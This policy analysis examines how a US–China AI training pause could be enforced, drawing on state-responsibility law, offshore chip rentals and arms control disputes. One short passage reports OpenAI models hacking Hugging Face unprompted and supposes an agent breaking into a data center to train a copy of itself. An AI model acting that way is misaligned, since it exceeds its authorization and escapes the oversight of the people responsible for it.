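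The first difficulty is agreeing on the rate. If Washington estimated a 2.1-fold gain a year and Beijing a sixfold one, their preferred caps would differ by a factor of about 23 after three years. A schedule that applied unless both governments agreed to change it would at least keep the cap changing if they deadlocked.

A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. To offset a threefold yearly gain for three years, the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one. The parties could start with a higher cap, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, but that would permit much more capable models from the beginning. A cap on new training, however low, also doesn't affect what people can do by running old models for longer.

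For a pause of a year or two, leaving research unrestricted seems better than policing it. If research made training three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would be nine times weaker after two years, and governments could allow for that when they set it. This approach would not work for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. After ten years of such gains, the cap would have to be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to stay as strict, and a single H100 could exceed that in 12 hours.

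## When is a state answerable for its companies, foreign data centers and open models?

Governments would sign a pause, but private companies do most of the work it would stop. If OpenAI or Alibaba trained a forbidden model, the other side would have to decide whether the company's government had cheated or only the company.

### The general law

The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts often rely on these articles, although they are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for an act that breaches one of its obligations if the act is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the act as the state's own.

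A state answers for all its organs, from the army to a provincial government, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. If a Chinese colonel used a military data center for a forbidden run, Beijing could not defend itself by saying he had broken the rules.

A company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and supplied the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that American officials had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia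 later accepted a looser test, "overall control", but the International Court kept its own test in 2007.

Under the stricter test, a government would answer for a forbidden training run only if it had directed that run. Giving the lab chips, electricity and $10 billion would not be enough, and neither would owning it. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July 2026 how to use their H200s, and Trump hosted the Stargate announcement, but neither fact would prove that a government had directed a particular run.

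A state can also become responsible later, by adopting private conduct as its own. The court treated the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran as the act of private militants, but held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to continue it. Similarly, if an American lab trained a forbidden model on its own initiative and the Pentagon put it into service, Beijing could argue that the United States had adopted the training. Verbal approval alone would probably not be enough, so the terms of a pause should specify that using a forbidden model counts as adoption.

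Iran was also responsible for the first days of the occupation, but for a different reason. It had failed to protect the embassy. A state can violate a duty to prevent harm even if it did not help cause it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for not warning the ships. How much a state has to do usually depends on what it knew and what it could have done, a standard known as due diligence.

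### A stricter rule from space law

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, even when private companies carry them out. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorize private activities and supervise them continuously (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*).

If a pause had a similar clause for AI training, Beijing would need to prove only that a forbidden run took place and that it was an American activity. It would not need evidence that Washington ordered the run, which it would probably never get. Washington would have to license every large run and keep checking it, so an unlicensed run would suggest a failure of supervision even if no official knew about it.

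But the treaty does not define "national", and a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian building owned by a Singaporean landlord. The treaty's article on damage avoids this problem by making several states liable: the one that launches an object, the one that procures the launch, and the one whose territory or facility is used. An AI version could cover both the state whose company orders a run and the state that hosts the chips.

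The treaty also lets the state that registers a space object keep jurisdiction over it in orbit. Governments could likewise register each large training run with one state, which would remain responsible for it wherever the chips were. If nobody had registered a run, every party connected with it would be responsible for it. This would be practical only for large runs, since no government could license every small fine-tuning job.

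### What the MIRI draft requires

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues also makes governments answerable for private training, regardless of who controls the company, because it would oblige each party to prevent dangerous development within its jurisdiction.

"Prevent" requires more than passing a law, but how much more is unclear. If it means guaranteeing the result, the United States would be in breach as soon as one of its companies exceeded the cap. If it means making reasonable efforts, as many duties of prevention do, the United States might have an adequate defense. The draft requires a government that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, but doesn't specify whether doing so promptly would excuse the government.

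The draft's ban on assisting prohibited research also applies across borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part under its authority.

The article on training has no such ban on assistance. A company could exceed the cap without doing any prohibited research by using an old, permitted method on too many chips. A government that helped it abroad might then argue that the ban did not apply. A reciprocal pause should extend the ban on assistance to training.

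### Four cases

In the following table, each government has promised to prevent forbidden training within its jurisdiction.

| Case | States that might answer | Evidence needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American lab trains against its government's orders | The United States | When officials learned of the run, and what they did next | Stop the run, seal the model and punish the company |
| A Chinese firm trains on rented chips in Malaysia | China, and Malaysia if it has joined | The lease, the access logs and the destination of the finished model | Malaysia cuts off the chips and China makes the firm surrender the model |
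| An American firm's subsidiary trains in the Emirates | The United States, and the Emirates if they have joined | Who ordered the run, and the terms on which the chips were exported | Washington orders the parent company to stop and revokes its export license |
| Volunteers improve an open model published before the pause | Parties where the volunteers or their coordinating server are | The total compute, the server's records and any state funding | Shut down the server and remove the new version from hosting sites |

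In the first case, the government's orders would protect it from responsibility under the general law, unless it had failed to enforce them. Under a clause like Article VI, it would be answerable even if it had enforced them.

#### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies already train models abroad. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The companies lease the computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

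Asia Times describes another case, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and reportedly rented about 300 Nvidia servers, apparently without breaking any law. Assuming eight H100s per server, the engineers could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

ByteDance later planned a much larger project. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install the chips. A B200 does just over twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so the project would have about the same computing capacity as Huawei's site at Horinger. Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned value, so the word "deploys" in the title is premature.

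These accounts appear to go back to the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The American rules of November 2026 may also have ended some of the arrangements. Rented chips probably matter more as a place to hide a run than for the overall balance of compute, since ChinaTalk reports a 16-fold American advantage even after counting what Chinese labs rent abroad.

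If the United States and China were the only parties to the pause, Malaysia would not be bound by it. The general rule against helping another state commit a wrongful act would not apply to Malaysia either, because a private company's training run is not China's act unless China directed or adopted it. China's own duty would depend on the meaning of "jurisdiction". If the word covered only territory, China would have no duty to stop a run in Malaysia. If it also covered Chinese companies abroad, China would have to stop the run, but the company might have rented the chips through a Singaporean subsidiary, which the law treats as a separate company.

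In June 2025 Malaysia's government was checking the reports about the engineers, according to Fortune (2025). The next month it introduced permits to stop buyers from moving advanced American chips to other countries. The permits don't show what the chips compute, and they may not have stopped the smuggling. The Decoder cites a report from late 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips from Southeast Asian data centers.

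If Malaysia joined the pause, it would need the right to inspect tenants' records. Reports like these would make it harder for its government to claim it had no reason to inspect them.

#### An American subsidiary in the Gulf

Under international law, a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. If an American lab set up an Emirati company to train its next model near Abu Dhabi, Washington could call the training run Emirati. Beijing would reply that the American parent company had ordered the run and would receive the model.

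Washington would struggle to claim that it couldn't stop the run. In 2024 it made G42, an Emirati AI company, sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. The Decoder reports that G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips, and that the sale also cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in it. If Washington could do that to a foreign company, it could presumably stop an American company's subsidiary. Under a due diligence standard, that influence would count against it.

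The American subsidiary and the Chinese tenant in Malaysia present the same problem, which may help the negotiators. If Washington wants Beijing to answer for ByteDance's training in Malaysia, it will have to accept the same rule for American companies in the Gulf. Each party should answer for training runs on its territory and for runs anywhere by companies its nationals control, including their subsidiaries. Otherwise either side could move its training abroad and claim to have paused.

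#### Volunteers and an open model

If a company published a model's weights before the pause, its state would not be in breach, because no obligation was in force at the time. People's continued use of the model does not turn a lawful publication into a breach. Without this principle, China, whose labs often publish their weights, could enter the pause already in violation.

Improving the model afterward is a new act. Suppose 1,000 volunteers around the world connect their home computers to train the model further, and each computer does a tenth of the work of an H100. Together they would have the equivalent of 100 H100s and, if no efficiency were lost, could reach the MIRI draft's cap on further training in 29 days. Even before then, the project would break the draft's rule against large undeclared groups of chips.

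It would be fairer to require each government to stop the volunteers on its own territory, and the government hosting the coordinating server to shut it down. Blaming the United States for the whole run just because 300 of the volunteers were American would make little sense. If the run had already finished, nobody could recall every copy of the result, so even honest governments would breach a duty to remove all copies.

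### Could one company end the pause?

Strict responsibility has an obvious danger. Suppose each country has ten companies able to break the pause, and each has a 2% chance a year of doing so against its government's orders. These figures are invented, and the companies are assumed to act independently. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so within three years is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%.

If every such run entitled the rival to resume development, the pause would probably end even if both governments were honest. A company that opposed the pause could even end it deliberately by starting such a run.

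But if Washington had to prove effective control, Beijing could privately tell a company what it wanted and later deny it. States have presented their own operations as the work of private citizens before. In 1960 Israeli intelligence agents captured Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official, in Argentina and took him to Israel. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described them to the UN Security Council as a "volunteer group".

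A pause could reduce both dangers by making a state answer for every large run by its companies, but not letting the rival resume after every one. The state would first have to stop the run, report it and seal the model. The rival could resume only if the government had known about the run and let it continue, missed a deadline for stopping it, or used the model.

The accused government should have to show what it knew and when, because it holds most of the records. In the Albanian case, the court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters. But it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania probably held any direct proof.

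A government could still abuse this arrangement by letting companies finish their runs and reporting them afterward. Sealing the models would remove much of the benefit, but nobody could rule out a surviving copy, and the engineers would keep what they had learned. Repeated incidents should therefore count against the government. With the invented figures, the chance of four or more of one country's companies going rogue in the same year is tiny, and the chance of four or more such incidents over three years is only about 0.3%.

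### Agents that act without authorization

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to by the company. The general rules on private conduct refer to persons and groups, and no settled law treats an AI agent as either, so the natural approach is to ask who was running the agent. OpenAI is a private company, so the attack was probably not an act of the United States, although a treaty requiring continuing supervision might have made the United States answerable for it.

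Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese data center and used the chips there to train a copy of itself beyond the cap. A rule based only on territory would make China answerable for a run it neither wanted nor knew about. It would be fairer to attribute the agent's actions to the company and make the United States answerable for them, while requiring China to switch off the chips once it noticed the run.

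Under the MIRI draft, a run like this would also create a presumption that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The company should be able to rebut that presumption with the agent's logs, but it should still be responsible for the run. Otherwise a developer could give its agents vague instructions and access to thousands of chips, then claim that nobody had authorized the result.

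## What do arms control disputes over unclear obligations show?

Two governments can agree on who did something but disagree about whether their agreement forbids it. Washington and Moscow have argued for years at a time over a large radar, a cruise missile and very small nuclear tests, and the dispute over tests now involves China too.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles, because a country that could shield itself from retaliation might be more willing to attack. It covered radars as well as interceptors because large radars take years to build, and a country that already had them could assemble a nationwide defense much sooner.

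Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as printed by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to put new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), also printed by the Federation, barred phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square meters exceeded three million. The main exceptions were radars at permitted missile defense and early-warning sites, and radars for "tracking objects in outer space" or monitoring arms agreements.

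The treaty's limit was numerical, but its exception for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose. The same radar at the same site could be legal if used for space tracking and illegal if used for early warning, and the treaty provided no test to distinguish the two uses.

In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across 4,000 km of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Nobody disputed where it was or which way it pointed, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

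Reagan (1984) told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and Reagan (1985) dropped the qualifier. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) cited "conclusive evidence" that the radar was mainly for detecting missiles, and pointed out that it closed the last gap in Soviet radar coverage. The details were in a classified version, but outsiders could judge a good deal from a map. Several prominent American supporters of arms control also rejected the Soviet explanation.

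At least one Soviet official privately agreed with them. In an internal note of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. Eleven months later, six senior officials suggested ways to settle the dispute in a memo, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They complained that the United States had put a similar radar into service in Greenland and was building another in England, although the treaty required such radars to be on national territory. Washington said it was modernizing old radars. The officials proposed that both sides mothball the disputed sites and drop their claims. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk on the condition that, for ten years, neither side used its right to leave the treaty.

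The US government refused to bargain over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough, that the US might declare a material breach, and that it could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. Moscow offered to turn the station into an international space center. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the argument had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give. American diplomats did look for a gentler solution, and one option in the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was to let Moscow dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site.

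In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership, although he had signed the 1987 memo himself. Dismantling had begun by the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and the treaty survived.

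Shevardnadze told the Americans that the Soviet Union had wanted an early-warning radar facing northeast, but the legal sites were in the far north, where the weather was brutal and construction had no local support. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the defense ministry chose the inland site largely to save money. If that is right, Washington was correct about the breach but wrong to suspect that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defense. Similarly, a Chinese lab might exceed a training limit to meet a commercial deadline, and Washington might wrongly conclude that Beijing had decided to race.

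### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 km. A missile's range was how far it could fly, even if nobody had flown it that far. Missiles for ships and aircraft were exempt, and a party could test them from a fixed launcher on land.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains how Russia used this exemption. Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia tested a new missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could have passed for a legal one, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. Under a training cap, a lab could use synthetic data to combine legal steps in a similar way.

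American officials took a long time to make their case in public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, they first had concerns in 2008 and first raised them with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation without naming the missile. It released the name in late 2017, and Coats described the tests a year later. One reason for the delay may be that no single test was a "smoking gun", as The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests. The United States also had sources to protect. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had found out.

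Russia denied any violation and did not acknowledge the 9M729 missile until Washington named it. Russia then said the missile could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it offered to display the missile if the United States would show that American launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers.

Russia displayed a canister for its 9M729 missile to foreign officers, but NATO officials stayed away. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019) describes the Russian diagrams, which gave the 9M729 nearly the same engine and fuel system as an older missile, the 9M728, but made it 53 cm longer. A Russian general quoted by TASS said that a heavier warhead and guidance system had cut its range by 10 km. That is physically plausible if the diagrams were accurate, but the officers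 could not check this by looking at a canister. The Americans argued that even an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew.

Russia, in turn, objected to American target rockets and armed drones, and Russian analysts accused the United States of moving a ship-based cruise missile launcher onto land, as Russia Matters notes. The launcher complaint concerned the Romanian site, which the United States had built for missile defense. The State Department (2018) replied that it had given Russia detailed explanations and that the NATO allies had affirmed American compliance.

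Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, citing China's absence from it as well as the Russian violation. The United States formally found Russia in material breach six weeks later. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States test-launched a missile that the treaty would have banned. The Pentagon confirmed that it had used the same type of launcher as in Romania, but said that the Romanian system was configured differently. Russia took the test as proof that its complaint was justified.

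Both countries had also developed missiles with stated ranges close to the limit. Russia's claimed range was 20 km below it. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that the American Precision Strike Missile was originally designed for a maximum range of 499 km, and that the United States tested it to a greater range in October 2021, when no treaty prohibited this.

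### Nuclear tests too small to detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define an explosion or set a minimum size. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any test that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy that releases. It allows subcritical experiments, which compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction. Russia has also said that the ban applies whatever the yield. The treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But all three have declared that they do not conduct nuclear explosions.

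This dispute concerns tests that a country could carry out inside a steel chamber, whereas the earlier moratoria concerned large explosions. A legal experiment and an illegal one may look identical from outside, and distant seismographs may record neither. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When questioned, he said only that Russia was able to run such tests. Two weeks later his agency asserted that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. A State Department report that August repeated the administration's concerns about possible testing by both Russia and China (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*). In 2020 US officials cited excavation and year-round activity at China's Lop Nur test site, which are signs of preparation at most. Russia and China denied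 the charges.

The State Department wrote in its *2020 Compliance Report* (2020) that telling a violation from a permissible difference in approach may take "significant time" because many concerns involve both secret sources and questions of interpretation.

On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. He did not say whether he meant missile flights, subcritical experiments or explosions. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and the Kremlin said that neither was a nuclear test. Three days later the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests were "noncritical explosions", which test a weapon's other parts without a nuclear blast. But Trump claimed in an interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.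 On 5 November Putin told officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of setting off a test explosion on 22 June 2020 and of muffling tests to hide them from seismographs. China denied it. Another American official said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. The treaty's monitoring organization in Vienna confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far below the network's reliable detection threshold of roughly 500 tons of TNT, and the organization said the data could not establish their cause. So outsiders could not settle the accusation even with a date, a place and a measurement.

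"On an equal basis" is a reciprocal condition, but it is close to unworkable because the United States can't match secret tests without knowing how large they are. If an American test was meant to equal a Chinese one but turned out a hundred times larger, China would have a real violation to respond to.

### How far do the disputes support a common lesson?

In the first two disputes, the accused government used an exemption based on purpose to defend or disguise its conduct. Moscow said that the radar was for watching space, and Russia tested a ground-based missile as if it were meant for ships or aircraft. Negotiators could easily write the same problem into an AI pause. If the terms forbade data centers above 100 MW "except for inference", either government could call any new site an inference center. The zero-yield dispute is different because the purpose of a tiny test doesn't matter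 legally, and the difficulty is that the test is nearly undetectable.

Secret evidence did persuade some outsiders. NATO's defense ministers urged Russia in 2019 to return to compliance, and allied governments can receive intelligence that isn't public. Countries without that access had to choose between an American assertion and a Russian denial. In an AI dispute, the countries without access would probably include some that host rented chips, and an investigation would need their cooperation.

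The disputes also lasted far longer than the estimated American lead in AI of seven months. The last column of the table gives each dispute's length as a multiple of that lead.

| Dispute | First public charge | Outcome | Time between | Number of seven-month leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | January 1984 | Soviet admission, October 1989 | 5 years 9 months | About 10 |
| 9M729 missile | July 2014 | End of the treaty, August 2019 | 5 years | About 9 |
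| Russian zero-yield tests | May 2019 | Unresolved in February 2026 | 6 years 9 months | About 12 |

Unclear wording explains only part of these delays. The radar was the easiest of the three to see, and Katayev's note shows that a Soviet official had conceded the point by 1986, but the Soviet Union did not admit it publicly for almost three more years. By then Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty that Washington would not conclude while the radar stood. Better wording might have made the Soviet explanation harder to defend, but an admission would have been just as embarrassing.

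Waiting also carried little risk for the United States. The Soviet Union never finished the radar. Russia did deploy the 9M729, but Jim Mattis, the American defense secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". A government that expected to lose its AI lead within months would act much sooner and on weaker evidence.

These disputes became famous because they went badly. Governments settle many other questions quietly, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often unclear terms cause trouble.

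### When definitions and data worked

A precise limit is little use if the other side can't measure compliance. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union never ratified but said they would observe, allowed each country one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry), or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. The Soviet Union declared one new missile, then tested another, the SS-25, which it argued was not a new type. American analysts had usable data on only one relevant test, because the Soviets encrypted much of the telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. Reagan called the missile a "probable" violation in 1984 and a violation in 1985, but Moscow never accepted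 that it was one.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exemptions. It also replaced some judgments with counting rules. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists assigns each existing type of missile the number of warheads listed in a shared database, so neither side had to argue about how many warheads a particular missile carried. For a new type, the count depended mainly on the largest number of warheads it had carried in flight tests.

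The negotiators also resolved one ambiguity before it could cause a dispute. START I banned long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. The United States had Pegasus, a three-stage rocket launched from an airplane to put satellites into orbit, which could easily be mistaken for the banned weapon from a distance. In January 1991 American negotiators stated in writing that Pegasus was neither a "weapon-delivery vehicle" nor a "ballistic missile" under the draft definitions, and the Soviet side accepted this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*.

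The Pegasus definition still depended on purpose, because a rocket that carries satellites is not a weapon. But START I tied purpose to an event that the other side might observe. If anyone tested or deployed even one missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. No equivalent rule applied to the Krasnoyarsk radar. The parties to a pause could similarly agree that if a group of chips registered for inference ever ran a forbidden training job, the whole group would count as training hardware from then on.

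START I also required some objects to be "distinguishable", and their owner had to make the difference visible to satellites or, failing that, to inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise require the owner of an inference center to make it distinguishable from a training site. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips would meet this requirement, and an inspector could check the cables without reading any customer's data. An owner could still use fast links everywhere, but the site would then count as a training site.

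A limit needs some tolerance even when compliance can be measured well. Under the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be a violation. A training cap could include a similar allowance for a lab that went 2% over because a hardware failure forced it to repeat part of a run. A larger allowance would encourage labs to use it every time.

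Pegasus is a single, easy case. The rocket did not threaten Moscow, relations were improving, and the United States raised the matter before anyone made an accusation. START's better record also owed much to inspections. Still, the Federation of American Scientists noted that in 2020, while accusing Russia over the INF Treaty and nuclear tests, the State Department found that Russia was complying with New START, the successor treaty. Russia apparently kept the agreement with detailed definitions, data exchanges and inspections while breaking one whose inspections had ended in 2001. But it may also have wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty banned more than anything New START denied it.

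### Where AI is harder, and where it may be easier

The Krasnoyarsk radar could not turn, so its location and direction were evidence of its purpose for as long as the building stood. Evidence about the use of AI chips is less lasting, because chips can switch from inference to training within a day. Fixed features such as slow cables help only until somebody replaces them.

Civilian use is also the normal case for AI. The space-tracking exemption covered only a handful of government radars, so the parties could have negotiated each one separately. A pause would have to leave room for thousands of commercial data centers, most of which their operators describe honestly. A compute cap, unlike a 500 km threshold, also weakens as algorithms improve.

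A violation of an AI pause would also be harder to undo. The Soviet Union corrected its breach by tearing down the radar, and Washington asked Russia to destroy the disputed missiles. If China demolished a data center after a forbidden training run, the model could still survive on a few disks, so an admission six years later would be worth much less than it was in the radar case.

Inspectors can check an AI training run afterwards by repeating part of it, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They cannot do this with a missile test, so the Americans could have learned the 9M729's full range from an old flight only if they had tracked it. But inspectors need the lab's records, data and code to repeat part of a run, so the parties would have to agree to that access before anyone was under suspicion.

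## Who should decide whether a breach occurred?

Each government could judge for itself whether a suspicious training run broke the terms of a pause, or the two could set up a joint commission to decide. They could also leave the ruling to a council of many states, or ask independent experts to establish the facts while governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach.

If a treaty doesn't say who decides whether a breach occurred, each state decides for itself. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified, a state that wants to end a treaty over a breach should notify the other side and normally wait three months for objections.

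A government that judges breaches by itself can decide quickly and doesn't have to reveal its intelligence sources. But the accused government has no reason to accept the verdict, and a government that wants to leave the pause can declare that its rival has broken it.

### A commission of two

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each country appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. Either commissioner could call an extra session. The commission's regulations had the commissioners take turns presiding and kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them. The regulations did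 not provide for a vote, a deadline for answers or a neutral member.

The Standing Consultative Commission spent its first three sessions agreeing on how each side would dismantle or replace old launchers and notify the other. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an American government account, says privacy made the exchanges more frank.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Senate examples of the commission's work in 1978. When the United States asked about new silos in Soviet missile fields, the Soviet side said they were for launch control, and Washington eventually accepted this. Moscow objected to shelters that hid work on American silos from satellites, and the Americans changed them. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted it was late in dismantling old launchers, then caught up within months. According to the press article *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, Vance's report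 drew largely on the commission's secret proceedings. The report found that Moscow had exploited loopholes but committed no clear-cut violations.

In these cases the accused could answer or correct the problem without giving up much. The commission could not compel an answer, because the ABM Treaty made the exchange of information voluntary and both sides had to agree to every decision. When Moscow stuck to its explanation, as it did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington could only ask again. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* adds that the Reagan administration played down the commission during its first term, and that public accusations of cheating made useful talks there harder.

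Its sessions would also be too far apart for an AI pause. One ended on 29 October 1975 and the next began five months later, on 29 March 1976. Five months is most of the estimated American lead in AI. A commission for an AI pause would need permanent staff who could meet within a day.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a larger group decides whether a breach occurred. The convention has 193 members and an Executive Council of 41. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification, and the other must reply within ten days. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the member that asked can request that the council obtain more information or have a group of experts examine the matter and report the facts.

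A country can reply by the deadline without resolving the dispute. In October 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia answered within days, largely with questions of its own.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. The accused can't refuse the inspection, and it must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment.

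No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2025, although the United States accused several members of violations in that time. Requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent, and it may learn what the accuser's spies had seen. It can also demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a powerful state would let inspectors in.

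The convention's experience in Syria shows that experts can establish facts about an attack without the power to rule on a breach. In 2014 the organization that administers the treaty sent a fact-finding mission, which could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A separate body, run jointly with the United Nations, named the culprits, including the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in November 2017, but the fact-finding mission continued. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organization identify those responsible.

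For an AI pause, experts could similarly report that a site contained 4,000 H100s and that its logs accounted for 60% of the chips' working time. Both governments might find this kind of report easier to accept than a verdict. They would still have to agree on the experts and let them into the site, and they could argue about how the chips were used in the other 40%.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a procedure designed so that no ally of the accused could block it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal's eight participants (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) sat on a Joint Commission, which generally decided by consensus.

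Access to suspicious sites was an exception. If Iran and the international nuclear inspectors couldn't agree on access within 14 days, the commission had seven days to advise on a solution. This took the votes of only five of its eight members, so the other five could outvote Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. Iran then had three days to comply, which limited the whole procedure to 24 days.

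A complaint that someone had broken the deal followed a longer route.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days, longer if all agree |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days, longer for the ministers if all agree |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion, which is not binding | 5 days |
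| The UN Security Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days |

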